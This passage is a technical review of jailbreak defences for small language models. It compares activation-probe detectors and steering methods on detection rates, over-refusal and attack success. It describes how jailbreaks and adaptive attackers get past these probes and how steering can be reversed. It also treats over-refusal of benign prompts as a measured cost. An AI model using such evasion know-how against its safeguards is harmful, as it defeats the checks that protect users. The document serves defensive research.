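Wang, Wei and colleagues trained classifiers on one collection of harmful requests and tested them on others. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) held out whole datasets, both malicious and benign. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) did the same and measured detection at a fixed false-positive rate. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested two probes on plain requests, jailbreaks and several kinds of benign prompt. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a detector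 that needs no jailbreaks for training.

| Study | New harmful requests | New attack methods | New benign prompts | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia and colleagues | Yes | No | No rate reported | No |
| Wang, Wei and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fomin | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| David and Fomin | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
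| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Partly" means that the training set still included other datasets with similar attacks. None of these studies changes only the topic. A new collection of harmful requests also brings new wording and formats, so a drop in detection could come from the topic, the wording or the format.

### Plain requests from another collection

Wang, Wei and colleagues used an SVM on the last-token activation, as GUARD-SLM does, but took the activation from the final layer. They trained it on Alpaca instructions and one harmful collection, either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions, with at most 500 prompts from each source. The table gives their results for the three small models, in per cent.

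| Model | Harmful training set | Accuracy, same sources | HarmBench detected | AdvBench detected | Dolly wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | BeaverTails | 99.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 | 15.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8 | 7.5 | 11.9 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 99.5 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 7.5 | 15.2 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BeaverTails | 99.2 | 10.5 | 12.1 | 18.6 |
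| Qwen2.5-7B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.8 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, both classifiers were more likely to flag a harmless Dolly prompt than a harmful request from HarmBench or AdvBench. Yet both had scored above 99% on prompts from their training sources.

To find out what the classifiers had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A classifier trained on Alpaca and the original AdvBench requests, using Llama-3.1-8B's activations, passed only 20.6% of the harmless AdvBench rewrites and flagged the rest. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites, the classifier passed 96.0%.

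So the classifier relied heavily on how AdvBench phrases its requests. Some of the rewrites are in odd English, which may have made them look less like Alpaca instructions and caused more false alarms. But false alarms were also common on ordinary English, with a false-positive rate of 40–80% on the harmless half of XSTest, whose questions contain alarming words.

When asked whether prompts were harmful, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Qwen2.5-14B correctly labelled at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench requests as harmful and at least 99.8% of Alpaca and Dolly prompts as safe. The information was therefore available to the models, but the classifier didn't detect it. The published results don't include the models' own labels for the harmless rewrites or XSTest, which would have been a harder test.

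These experiments are a severe test because each classifier was trained on only one collection of harmful prompts, whereas GUARD-SLM took its direct malicious prompts from at least two. A broader training set should help, and the next study measures how much.

### Leaving out whole datasets

Fomin, who works at Zenity, a company that makes security products for AI agents, assembled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. They include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and five purely benign sources. He trained a linear probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. For comparison, he also split the data at random, so that every dataset appeared in both the training and test sets.

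| Model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Detection differs little between models on the random split, but when datasets are left out of training, the two smallest models show the largest losses. Both are Qwen models, so the cause might be the model family rather than size, but a probe that works on an 8-billion-parameter model may not work on a smaller one. For example, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool results, on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B.

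On Llama-3.1-8B, with the usual threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench requests when AdvBench was left out of its training data. Wang, Wei and colleagues found only 15–42% on the same model, so varied training data helps. But the probe caught only 42.8% of HarmBench requests and 55.8% of the prompts in one collection of jailbreaks.

The HarmBench result is hard to reconcile with GUARD-SLM, which flagged up to 99.5% of plain HarmBench requests on Llama-2. Fomin used 400 HarmBench prompts, while Mia and colleagues apparently used 200. The larger set probably includes requests for copyrighted text, which look harmless. The benign training data may matter more than the difference in test sets. Fomin's probe had to learn to treat emails, technical questions and business requests as benign. GUARD-SLM's benign examples all came from Alpaca, so its classifier could have reached a high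 detection rate by flagging whatever didn't resemble an Alpaca instruction. Measuring its false-positive rate on varied benign prompts would show whether it does this.

Fomin's results also show that the false-alarm rate depends heavily on the source of the prompts. When he left out each benign dataset in turn, the probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of Dolly prompts, 2.0% of OpenOrca, 4.9% of softAge, 7.6% of a collection of ranked chat prompts and 17.4% of the emails in the Enron archive. GUARD-SLM's benign test prompts came from Dolly, the dataset with the lowest rate. An operator whose users paste in emails could see 40 times as many false alarms as a test on Dolly would predict.

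Detection also depended on which token the classifier read. Fomin normally used the last token of the user's message. Switching to the last token of the markers that open the assistant's turn raised detection on HarmBench from 43% to 65%, but lowered it from 71% to 29% on a set of injections in emails. No layer or token position was best for every dataset.

### Why does the random split flatter the classifier?

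Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign, so a classifier can predict the label for these just by recognising the dataset. A separate linear classifier identified the source dataset with 89.1% accuracy from the same final-layer activations.

Accuracy also drops on datasets that contain both labels, so single-label datasets don't fully explain the gap. On one half-malicious, half-benign dataset, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test split but 69.1% when Fomin left the dataset out of training. He also tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples and training the classifier to ignore the source, but they changed performance on left-out datasets by only −1.75 to +0.7 percentage points, far too little to close the gap.

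The worst of the seven removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identify a prompt's dataset. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify the dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so it may not be possible to remove one kind of information and keep the other.

At a threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks and flagged 6.8% of benign prompts. At 0.9, it caught 59.5% and flagged 3.7%. Llama Guard, a guard model, caught only 28.9% of the same jailbreaks and flagged 3.0% of benign prompts. It did better on plain harmful requests, catching 97.4% compared with the probe's 64.7% at the 0.9 threshold. In *Looking Inside*, its own account of the work, Zenity Labs calls the probe's false-positive rate "still quite high" and recommends using the probe only as one part of a larger system. This assessment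 is more credible because a security vendor has little reason to undersell its own detector.

### How much detection is left at a false-positive rate of 1%?

David and Fomin, also at Zenity, tested probes on nine malicious datasets, each absent from the probe's training data, and measured the share of attacks caught when 1% of benign prompts are flagged. They also tried the added suffix that Guan and colleagues left out of their comparison of pooling rules. The program appends a 29-token suffix to the user's text, asking the model to classify the input, and reads the activation at the end of the suffix. It then discards the model's saved states for the suffix so that the instruction doesn't affect the answer.

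The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The detection rates are percentages at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the averages cover all nine datasets.

| Added instruction | Average AUROC | Average detection | AdvBench | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.898 | 30.9 | 77.7 | 24.2 | 18.0 |
| Classify as A or B | 0.934 | 22.5 | 36.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | 0.936 | 50.5 | 94.4 | 44.8 | 42.7 |

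Without the suffix, the probe missed more than four in five WildJailbreak prompts, even though its AUROC on that dataset was 0.917. Most of the area AUROC measures lies at false-positive rates no operator would accept.

A suffix asking the model to sort prompts into meaningless classes A and B raised the probe's AUROC almost as much as a suffix naming the real classes, malicious and benign. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught fewer attacks with the A/B suffix than with no suffix, and far more with the malicious-or-benign suffix. Comparing only AUROCs would miss this difference.

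The malicious-or-benign suffix improves detection with little extra compute, and it might help a classifier like GUARD-SLM's, which also reads one token. However, more than half of HarmBench and WildJailbreak prompts still go undetected. The gain also varies between models. On Qwen3.5-9B, which is slightly too large to count as a small language model, detection of WildJailbreak prompts rose only from 12.4% to 19.3%.

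Even these figures may overstate how well detection works in deployment. Researchers usually set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate using the benign prompts in the test itself. An operator has to choose a threshold beforehand, using whatever benign prompts are available, and the false-positive rate may be different on real traffic.

### A threshold that doesn't transfer

Alotaibi and Ahmed trained linear probes on a middle layer and an early layer of Vicuna-7B, one of the three models in the GUARD-SLM study, and set each probe's threshold to block 1% of 805 general instructions. They then tested the probes on JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 similar but harmless ones, and on 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

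| Measure | Middle-layer probe | Early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful against benign requests | 0.933 | 0.643 |
| AUROC, one harmless collection against another | 0.792 | 0.866 |
| Direct harmful requests blocked | 89% | 21% |
| General instructions blocked | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Matched benign requests blocked | 26% | 7% |
| OR-Bench prompts blocked | 15% | 1% |

A probe that detected only harm would score about 0.5 when comparing two harmless collections of prompts. The early-layer probe scored 0.866, well above its 0.643 for harmful against benign requests, so it had mostly learned to distinguish subjects or styles. The middle-layer probe separated harmful from benign requests better than it separated the two harmless collections, but it still scored 0.792 on the collections, so it also responded strongly to a prompt's source.

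With a threshold meant to block 1% of benign prompts, the middle-layer probe blocked 26 of the 100 matched benign requests. Over-refusal, which also counts the model's own refusals, was 0.26 with this probe and 0.08 without any defence, so the probe must have blocked all eight requests that Vicuna refused without it, plus 18 others. The early-layer probe blocked seven requests and raised over-refusal to 0.15, so it blocked none of the requests that Vicuna refused. This fits the idea that the middle layer carries information related to the model's own refusals and the early layer does not, though the counts are small.

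### A block rate is not a measure of protection

The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 direct harmful requests, but the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests to which Vicuna gave harmful answers, fell only from 7% without a defence to 3% with the probe. The probe mainly blocked requests that the model would have refused anyway.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also appended a fixed adversarial suffix to each request. The probe then blocked 22% of the prompts, but ASR fell only from 32% to 29%. If the blocked prompts had been a random sample, ASR would have fallen to about 25%, so the probe was somewhat more likely to catch attacks that would have failed anyway.

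The clearest case is Llama-2-7B, which refuses much more readily than Vicuna. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 attack prompts, 100 from each of eight separate searches, and recorded whether each succeeded with and without the probe. The probe blocked 514 of them (64%), but nearly all of those would have failed anyway. The correlation between outcomes with and without the probe was 0.965, where 1 would mean that the probe made no difference to any attack.

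To see how this can happen, suppose that 120 of the 800 prompts would succeed against the undefended model and 680 would fail. A filter that blocks 514 of the 680 has a block rate of 64% and prevents nothing. Another filter that blocks only the 120 has a block rate of 15% and prevents everything. (The 120 is invented.)

A much simpler defence in the same experiment came closer to the second filter. It calculated a statistic from the prompt's tokens without using a language model, and blocked 295 of the 800 prompts. Its outcomes correlated at only 0.520 with those of the undefended model, because it stopped many attacks that would have worked. But on Vicuna it blocked only seven of 800 prompts, so it is not a general solution.

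Many of the attacks in GUARD-SLM's tests also fail on Llama-2 without the classifier, so its detection rates don't show what share of otherwise successful attacks it stops. The operator of a model that already refuses well should measure that share. On a model that complies easily, it is closer to the detection rate.

### When the attacker knows about the classifier

An adaptive attacker got all 300 attack prompts past the middle-layer probe on Vicuna. The attack success rate was 73% with the probe and 74% without it. A second attack method, which made about one thirtieth as many attempts, succeeded 21% of the time with the probe and 22% without it.

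On Llama-2, the probe blocked 48 of 100 prompts that an attacker had tailored to the probe. But the attack on the undefended model had succeeded for only one of those 48 requests, so the probe was again mostly blocking attacks that already failed.

GUARD-SLM might do better, since it was trained on thousands of jailbreaks and its decision boundary can curve, but this would need to be tested. Anyone who downloads an open model and its classifier can test prompts against both as often as they like, and many small models are used this way. Attacks are harder for someone who can reach the model only through a service that hides the classifier's result.

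A single adaptive test can prove that a defence is weak, but a defence that withstands one adaptive attack may still fail against another. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested a guard model with 8 billion parameters. The first attack method succeeded against it only 3% of the time, but the second succeeded 19% of the time with far fewer attempts.

### Can a detector work without seeing any jailbreaks?

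One way to keep a classifier from learning the wrappings in its training set is to train it without any. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), a detector built by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, learns how benign prompts behave as they pass through the model's layers and flags any prompt that behaves differently.

MTK keeps a fixed bank of reference prompts. At each layer, it ranks them by closeness to the new prompt and records the ranks of the nearest benign ones. A benign prompt should have benign neighbours throughout, with ranks such as 1, 1, 2, 1 (the ranks here are invented). A jailbreak tends to start among harmful requests and move towards benign ones in later layers, with ranks such as 9, 7, 3, 1. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, learns the usual sequences from benign prompts alone and flags unusual ones.

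On Llama-2-7B, MTK detected 95% of jailbreaks, with false-positive rates of 5% on ordinary benign prompts from Dolly and 2% on OR-Bench. The OR-Bench rate is low compared with that of the middle-layer probe on Vicuna, which blocked 15% of a sample from the same collection with a threshold meant to be stricter. MTK may avoid some of the false alarms that individual words cause because it compares a prompt's neighbours at many layers.

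The 5% result on Dolly is much less impressive because Dolly was the easiest benign source in Fomin's tests. If 100 of 100,000 prompts were jailbreaks, as in the earlier example, only about 2% of MTK's refusals would be correct.

MTK's 95% detection rate probably doesn't hold for every attack either. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.94 over ten attacks on Llama-2-7B, whereas a detector that catches 95% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate would normally have an AUROC of at least 0.95. However, the scores vary little between attacks (a standard deviation of about 0.015), which is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on one kind of wrapping.

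All ten attacks started from AdvBench requests, and the paper also names AdvBench as a possible source for the harmful reference prompts. The harmful topics in the attacks therefore probably overlapped with those in the reference prompts, even though the attack methods were new to the detector. Probes perform differently on AdvBench and HarmBench, so repeating the test with HarmBench requests would be informative.

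Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also attacked MTK with full knowledge of how it works, and it still detected 85% of the prompts on Vicuna-7B. HiddenDetect, an earlier activation-based detector, detected almost none when they attacked it in a similar way. MTK's result is the best against an adaptive attacker among the activation-based detectors considered here. But the same researchers designed both the defence and the attack, and an outsider using another method might evade MTK more often.

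### Separating the request from its framing

Classifiers usually mix a prompt's goal (what the user requests) with its framing (how the user presents the request). In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two. They target fluent jailbreaks, such as those PAIR produces, which keep the harmful goal but use a story or a role to make the model more willing to comply.

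They built a training corpus of prompt pairs that share either a goal or a framing, but not both. For example, one pair with a shared goal asks for help with cheating in online exams, once as a film script and once in another form. A small network then learns to split each activation into a goal vector and a framing vector. Training brings goal vectors together when two prompts share a goal, brings framing vectors together when they share a framing, and discourages overlap between the goal and framing vectors. It also requires that the original activation can be rebuilt from both vectors, so that the network doesn't discard useful information.

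The resulting detector, FrameShield, looks for anomalies only in the framing vector. Farzam and colleagues report that it improves detection across several model families. Because it examines only the framing, it would suit only a model that refuses plain harmful requests by itself, and it could flag harmless prompts with unusual framing. The paired corpus could also be used to test whether other classifiers respond to the goal or the framing.

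### A test that would settle the question

For a particular small model, an experiment could test new topics, attacks and benign traffic together:

1. Collect at least five benign sources that differ in form, such as everyday instructions, emails, code, long documents and harmless questions with alarming words. Collect the nine attacks from the GUARD-SLM study and two separate sets of harmful requests.
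2. Leave out one attack method and one benign source completely, and train on the rest. Use one set of harmful requests for training and the other for testing. Choose the layer and all settings from the training sources alone.
3. Set the threshold so that the classifier flags 1% of unused benign prompts from the training sources, then freeze it.
4. Measure the detection rate on the attack method left out and the false-positive rate on the benign source left out. Also measure how often the classifier flags harmless requests in the new attack's wrapping.
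5. Send every attack prompt to the undefended model, and count how many of the blocked prompts would have drawn a harmful answer.
6. Repeat for every combination of attack and benign source.

Pairing nine attacks with five benign sources gives 45 combinations, or 1,440 classifiers if the researchers try all 32 layers. All of them could use the same stored activations. Each benign source should supply about 3,000 test prompts. A true false-positive rate of 1% would then produce about 30 false alarms, enough to estimate that the rate is between roughly 0.7% and 1.4%.

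The experiment should report two detection rates for each combination. The first, measured at the frozen threshold, is the rate an operator would get, though the new traffic may also change the number of false alarms. The second is measured after adjusting the threshold to give exactly 1% false positives on the new traffic, so that classifiers can be compared. If detection is poor at the frozen threshold but good after the adjustment, the operator can fix the problem by collecting benign prompts from their own users and resetting the threshold. If detection is poor at both, the classifier hasn't learned to recognise the new attack.

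A classifier that reads only the prompt's text should be tested on the same 45 combinations, to show what the activations add. The defence should be tested separately against adaptive attackers, using at least two attack methods, preferably run by people who didn't build it.

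## How do steering-based defences work, and what do they report?

A steering-based defence changes a model's activations so that the model refuses, whereas a token-activation classifier only reads them and blocks prompts it classes as jailbreaks. Steering every prompt towards refusal can stop all the jailbreaks in a test, but it ruins the model for ordinary use. Newer designs therefore vary the steering from prompt to prompt. On models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the best of them have average attack success rates (ASRs) of about 3% to 8%, with little loss on benign prompts, according to their designers. However, two teams that tested the same rival defences got very different results.

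### Adding refusal to an activation

Steering starts with two sets of prompts, one that the model refuses and one that it answers. The developer records the last-token activation for each prompt at a chosen layer and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(refused) − mean(answered)

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, describe this as the usual way to find a refusal vector. During generation, the program adds a multiple of v to the activation at that layer:

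h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Later layers process h′ as if the model had computed it, and the model's parameters stay the same.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the model refused whenever the first exceeded 3. The second represents something else, such as the subject of the question. If refused prompts average (5, 1) and answered prompts average (1, 3), the difference is v = (4, −2). The table shows how steering at three strengths affects a jailbreak at (1.5, 4) and a benign prompt at (0, 2). The model would answer both without steering.

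| α | Jailbreak moves to | Result | Benign prompt moves to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (2.5, 3.5) | Answers | (1, 1.5) | Answers |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 3) | Refuses | (2, 1) | Answers |
| 1 | (5.5, 2) | Refuses | (4, 0) | Refuses |

Only α = 0.5 gives the right result for both prompts. At α = 1, the benign prompt ends up in the refusal region. Its second number also drops from 2 to 0, so the model might answer badly even if it didn't refuse.

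The middle setting works because the benign prompt starts further from the boundary than the jailbreak. If the benign prompt's first number had also been 1.5, any α that made the model refuse the jailbreak would have made it refuse the benign prompt too.

### Does refusal follow a single direction?

The idea that one vector might be enough comes largely from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024). According to Xu's summary in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, removing the direction made models refuse fewer harmful prompts, and adding it could make them refuse harmless ones.

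Xu also tried such a vector on Llama-3.2-1B. An automated search produced an adversarial suffix for each of 800 harmful prompts, but the model complied with only 47. To build the vector, Xu took activations at layer 9 from the first eight tokens of each reply and subtracted the average for compliant replies from the average for refusals. Without steering, 14 test prompts drew harmful replies. Four still did at a strength of 0.5, and three at 1.5. All 50 benign prompts still got normal answers at 1.5. This is encouraging for such a small model, but with only 50 prompts tested, the true failure rate on benign prompts could still be as high as about 6%.

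Later work suggests that a single refusal direction is a simplification. Sheng and colleagues review methods that treat the refusal vector as a mixture of several directions, each tied to a different reason for refusing. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measures how harmful a prompt looks separately from how close the model is to refusing it.

In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) shifted the activations of harmful prompts in random directions on Vicuna-7B. The model refused more than 99% of the prompts at first, and refused fewer as the shift grew. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has almost no component along any particular vector, so losing one refusal direction cannot easily explain the drop. But some of the drop may only mean that the shift broke the model, because Gao and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a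 failure to refuse.

### Constant steering on small models

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the same vector for every prompt. Guan and colleagues built their version from 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe answers and scaled the vector to a length of 1. They also tested a method based on inference-time intervention, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make models more truthful. This method takes its direction from a linear probe, whereas CAA uses a difference in average activations. If the probe is trained on standardised activations, each number in the steering vector is proportional to wᵢ/σᵢ, where wᵢ is the probe's weight for the corresponding activation and σᵢ is that activation's standard deviation.

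On Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, neither method changed ASR by more than 1.5 percentage points in the main tests. A push of length 1 may be too small. In the random-shift experiment on Vicuna-7B, refusals dropped sharply only after a shift of 10 to 20 at the first layer, and deeper layers needed larger shifts.

Flow-based steering replaces the fixed vector with a small neural network that learns to carry the activations of unsafe answers towards those of safe ones. At each point, the network predicts a direction and speed, u(h, t). Guan and colleagues take three steps of the form

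h ← h + (T/3) · u(h, t)

where T sets the strength. Because the network recalculates u after every step, two prompts can move in different directions.

Guan and colleagues also tried each method at several layers and strengths, using 500 attack prompts and 200 benign ones. The strengths run from 0.5 to 4 for CAA and from 0.5 to 1.5 for flow. The table gives ASR followed by over-refusal, both in per cent.

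| Method, model and layer | No steering | Weakest | Second | Third | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 12 | 60.6 / 22.0 | 59.2 / 21.0 | 60.8 / 20.5 | 57.4 / 18.0 | 51.4 / 16.5 |
| CAA, Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 38.8 / 11.5 | 44.4 / 9.5 | 45.6 / 7.5 | 53.2 / 4.0 | 61.8 / 2.0 |
| Flow, Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 12 | 48.4 / 23.5 | 42.8 / 27.0 | 38.8 / 27.5 | 32.0 / 26.5 | 26.2 / 29.0 |
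| Flow, Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 39.6 / 17.5 | 30.6 / 16.5 | 26.6 / 12.0 | 26.0 / 11.0 | 47.4 / 10.0 |

On Llama, CAA made the model answer more harmful prompts and more harmless ones. A likely reason is that a safe answer need not be a refusal. If many of the safe answers in the training pairs were helpful replies, the vector would point towards helpfulness as much as towards caution.

The probe-derived direction had little effect at any strength. On Llama at layer 16, it raised the attack success rate from 38.8% to at most 43.6%. A direction that separates safe from unsafe answers does not necessarily control refusal, so a good classifier may not provide a good steering vector.

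Flow worked better, but its strongest push, which gave the lowest ASR on Qwen at layer 12, raised ASR above the undefended level on Llama at layer 8. The layer mattered just as much, since flow at Llama's layer 28 never lowered ASR by more than 1.5 points.

Flow also had worse side effects on the smaller model. In the main tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, it reduced ASR from 83.3% to 65.2% under the AIM jailbreak and from 34.9% to 25.6% under refusal suppression. But over-refusal rose from 47.6% to 63.2%, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 57.6% to 43.2%. On Llama-3.1-8B, flow halved ASR under refusal suppression, from 29.7% to 14.4%, but hardly reduced it under AIM (16.6% to 15.3%). Over-refusal rose by only 4 points, and MMLU accuracy barely changed.

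### Why one strength does not suit every prompt

Zhao and colleagues measured where prompts lie along the refusal direction on Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts with a lower position need stronger steering to make the model refuse. Among prompts that the model answered, AutoDAN jailbreaks averaged −74.8, ordinary instructions −51.0 and GCG jailbreaks −26.4.

These measurements show the same problem as the two-dimensional example. A constant push strong enough to make the model refuse a typical AutoDAN prompt would also make it refuse a typical ordinary instruction, which starts closer to refusal. GCG prompts need a smaller push than either.

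Designers limit the effect of steering on benign prompts in two main ways. The first is to refine the steering vector. Jailbreak Antidote finds its direction with PCA and changes only some of the numbers in each activation. Surgical tries to separate the direction behind mistaken refusals from the one behind correct refusals. Both methods still steer every prompt. The second way is to vary the steering strength by prompt, so that benign prompts are steered little or not at all.

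### Steering only suspicious prompts

Conditional activation steering (CAST) compares the prompt's activation with a stored pattern for malicious prompts. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, CAST adds the refusal vector; otherwise α is zero and the model runs normally. CAST is therefore a token-activation classifier with a different response to flagged prompts, and it can fail in the same ways. It can miss a jailbreak and leave the model unprotected, or flag a harmless prompt and push the model towards refusing it.

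Zhao and colleagues argue that CAST separates only plain harmful requests from benign ones and so misses jailbreaks that resemble benign prompts. JBShield, another 2025 defence, also analyses which concepts a prompt activates and then manipulates them, but neither Zhao and colleagues nor Sheng and colleagues included it in their comparisons.

AdaSteer, the defence that Zhao and colleagues built, has no on-off switch. It adds two vectors:

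h′ = h + λᵣv_R + λ_c v_H

The refusal vector v_R is the average activation for harmful prompts the model refused minus the average for harmful prompts it answered. Using harmful prompts in both groups helps keep harmfulness out of the vector. The strength λᵣ increases as a prompt's position along the refusal direction decreases. A second strength, λ_c, pushes the model towards answering and increases as a prompt looks more benign.

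On Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN prompts averaged λᵣ = 0.22 and λ_c = 0.03. Safe XSTest questions got 0.08 and 0.32, so they were pushed much more strongly towards being answered.

The formula for v_H projects the harmfulness direction onto the refusal direction, v_R, so as written it makes v_H a multiple of v_R at each layer. AdaSteer then moves activations back and forth along one line, and its measure of harmfulness affects only how far they move. This fits the 2024 finding better than one would expect from a method with two vectors.

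The second term helps the model keep answering safe questions. Without it, ASR on Llama stayed at about 8%, but the share of safe questions that the model failed to answer fully rose from 2% to 26%.

AlphaSteer instead learns a matrix Δ and computes

h′ = h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues want Δh to be zero for benign prompts and equal to the refusal vector r for malicious ones. To achieve the first goal, they let Δ respond only to directions in which benign activations hardly vary. They then fit Δ to the malicious activations by regularised least squares, which penalises large values.

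Because the target is the same vector r for every malicious prompt, the solution to their equation has the form Δ = ruᵀ, where u is a single learned vector. The steering rule then becomes

h′ = h + λ(u·h)r

and u·h is a linear probe's score without an offset. In two dimensions, suppose that benign activations always had a second number of 0, and let u = (0, 0.5). A benign prompt at (5, 0) scores 0 and does not move. A malicious prompt at (3, 2) scores 1 and gets the full push, and an unusual benign prompt at (5, 0.4) gets a fifth of it.

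AlphaSteer therefore contains a detector, although it has no threshold. Its protection depends on whether u generalises, and linear probes often did poorly on datasets they weren't trained on. Benign activations vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat the directions with the least variation as empty. As a result, benign prompts still get a small push.

### Results on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters

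Sheng and colleagues tested these designs against seven jailbreaks, each applied to 100 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. They report the share of attacks that each defence stopped. The table converts these shares to ASRs and gives the simple mean across the seven jailbreaks. Over-refusal is measured on XSTest's safe questions, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. All figures are percentages.

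| Defence | ASR, Llama-3.1-8B | Over-refusal | GSM8K | ASR, Qwen2.5-7B | Over-refusal | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 7.6 | 81 | 79.4 | 2.8 | 96 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 0.0 | 96.0 | 65 | 0.0 | 28.4 | 1 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 23.0 | 15.2 | 81 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 78 |
| Surgical | 17.1 | 38.0 | 80 | 19.7 | 28.0 | 66 |
| CAST | 16.9 | 10.0 | 0 | 32.7 | 6.4 | 0 |
| AlphaSteer | 7.3 | 8.8 | 84 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 95 |

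The plain refusal vector stopped every attack, but its side effects differed between the models. Llama refused nearly all the safe questions and still solved most of the mathematics problems. Qwen complied with most of the safe questions but solved only 1% of the problems. Measuring only over-refusal would have missed most of the damage to Qwen.

CAST solved no mathematics problems on either model, yet its over-refusal was low. Sheng and colleagues conclude that its detector mistook mathematics for malicious prompts. If so, the failure came from the detector rather than the steering vector, and setting the detector's threshold on varied benign prompts might have prevented it. No operator would deploy a setting that failed every problem, so the zero scores probably reflect this configuration more than conditional steering in general.

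AlphaSteer has the best overall results in the table, but an outside test was less favourable. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which adjusts the steering strength separately for each token, reports a better trade-off than AlphaSteer on all three models it tested, using MMLU to measure capability. AlphaSteer did especially badly on Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models on which Sheng and colleagues found almost no loss.

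AdaSteer's own results are similar to AlphaSteer's. Zhao and colleagues also tested seven attacks, six of which were the same as AlphaSteer's. The mean ASR fell from 55.4% to 8.1% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 58.6% to 8.3% on Qwen2.5-7B. Over-refusal, measured on XSTest and the similar OKTest, fell from 5.6% to 2.2% on Llama but rose from 5.0% to 8.9% on Qwen. General answer quality hardly changed on either model. Zhao and colleagues found the directions using only 13 to 15 harmful prompts that each model had answered, but they then tuned the strengths on four other jailbreak templates and on benign prompts.

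### Two teams, the same defences, different results

The AlphaSteer and AdaSteer studies share three authors. Both tested Jailbreak Antidote, Surgical and CAST on Qwen2.5-7B, with 100 AdvBench requests per attack and GPT-4o as the judge, so their results for individual attacks should be close. The table gives some of the largest differences in ASR, in per cent.

| Defence and attack, Qwen2.5-7B | Sheng and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
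|---|---|---|
| None, AIM | 75 | 8 |
| None, AutoDAN | 98 | 53 |
| Jailbreak Antidote, AutoDAN | 96 | 14 |
| Jailbreak Antidote, ReNeLLM | 27 | 97 |
| Surgical, Cipher | 33 | 100 |
| CAST, ReNeLLM | 0 | 99 |

(ReNeLLM uses a language model to rewrite the request and hide it in a task such as completing code.)

The first row is the most surprising, because AIM is a fixed template and there was no defence to configure. Random sampling of requests is unlikely to explain a 67-point difference. The teams may have used different system prompts, versions of the template or instructions to the judge.

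When a defence is in place, the choice of layer and steering strength could add to the difference. The designers of a new defence also have more reason to tune it than its rivals. Neither set of figures is reliable enough to rank Jailbreak Antidote, Surgical and CAST.

These tests also don't show what an informed attacker could do. AdaSteer is called adaptive because it adjusts its steering strength to each prompt. Zhao and colleagues generated six of their seven attacks with EasyJailbreak, a standard toolkit, rather than tailoring them to the defence. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks were not adaptive. An attacker with access to the model's activations could also reverse the steering, and Sheng and colleagues warn that a negative refusal vector could make jailbreaks easier.

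### Keeping activations within limits

Activation Boundary Defense, which Gao and colleagues introduced, has no refusal vector. They observed that jailbreaks move activations out of the region where harmful prompts normally lie, especially in early and middle layers. Their defence pulls extreme values back towards the layer's mean μ. For each number x that it adjusts, it computes

x′ = μ + a · tanh(b(x − μ))

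Tanh is almost linear near zero and levels off at ±1, so x′ is never further than a from the mean. With μ = 0 and a = b = 1, a value of 0.1 stays at about 0.10 and a value of 3 becomes 0.995.

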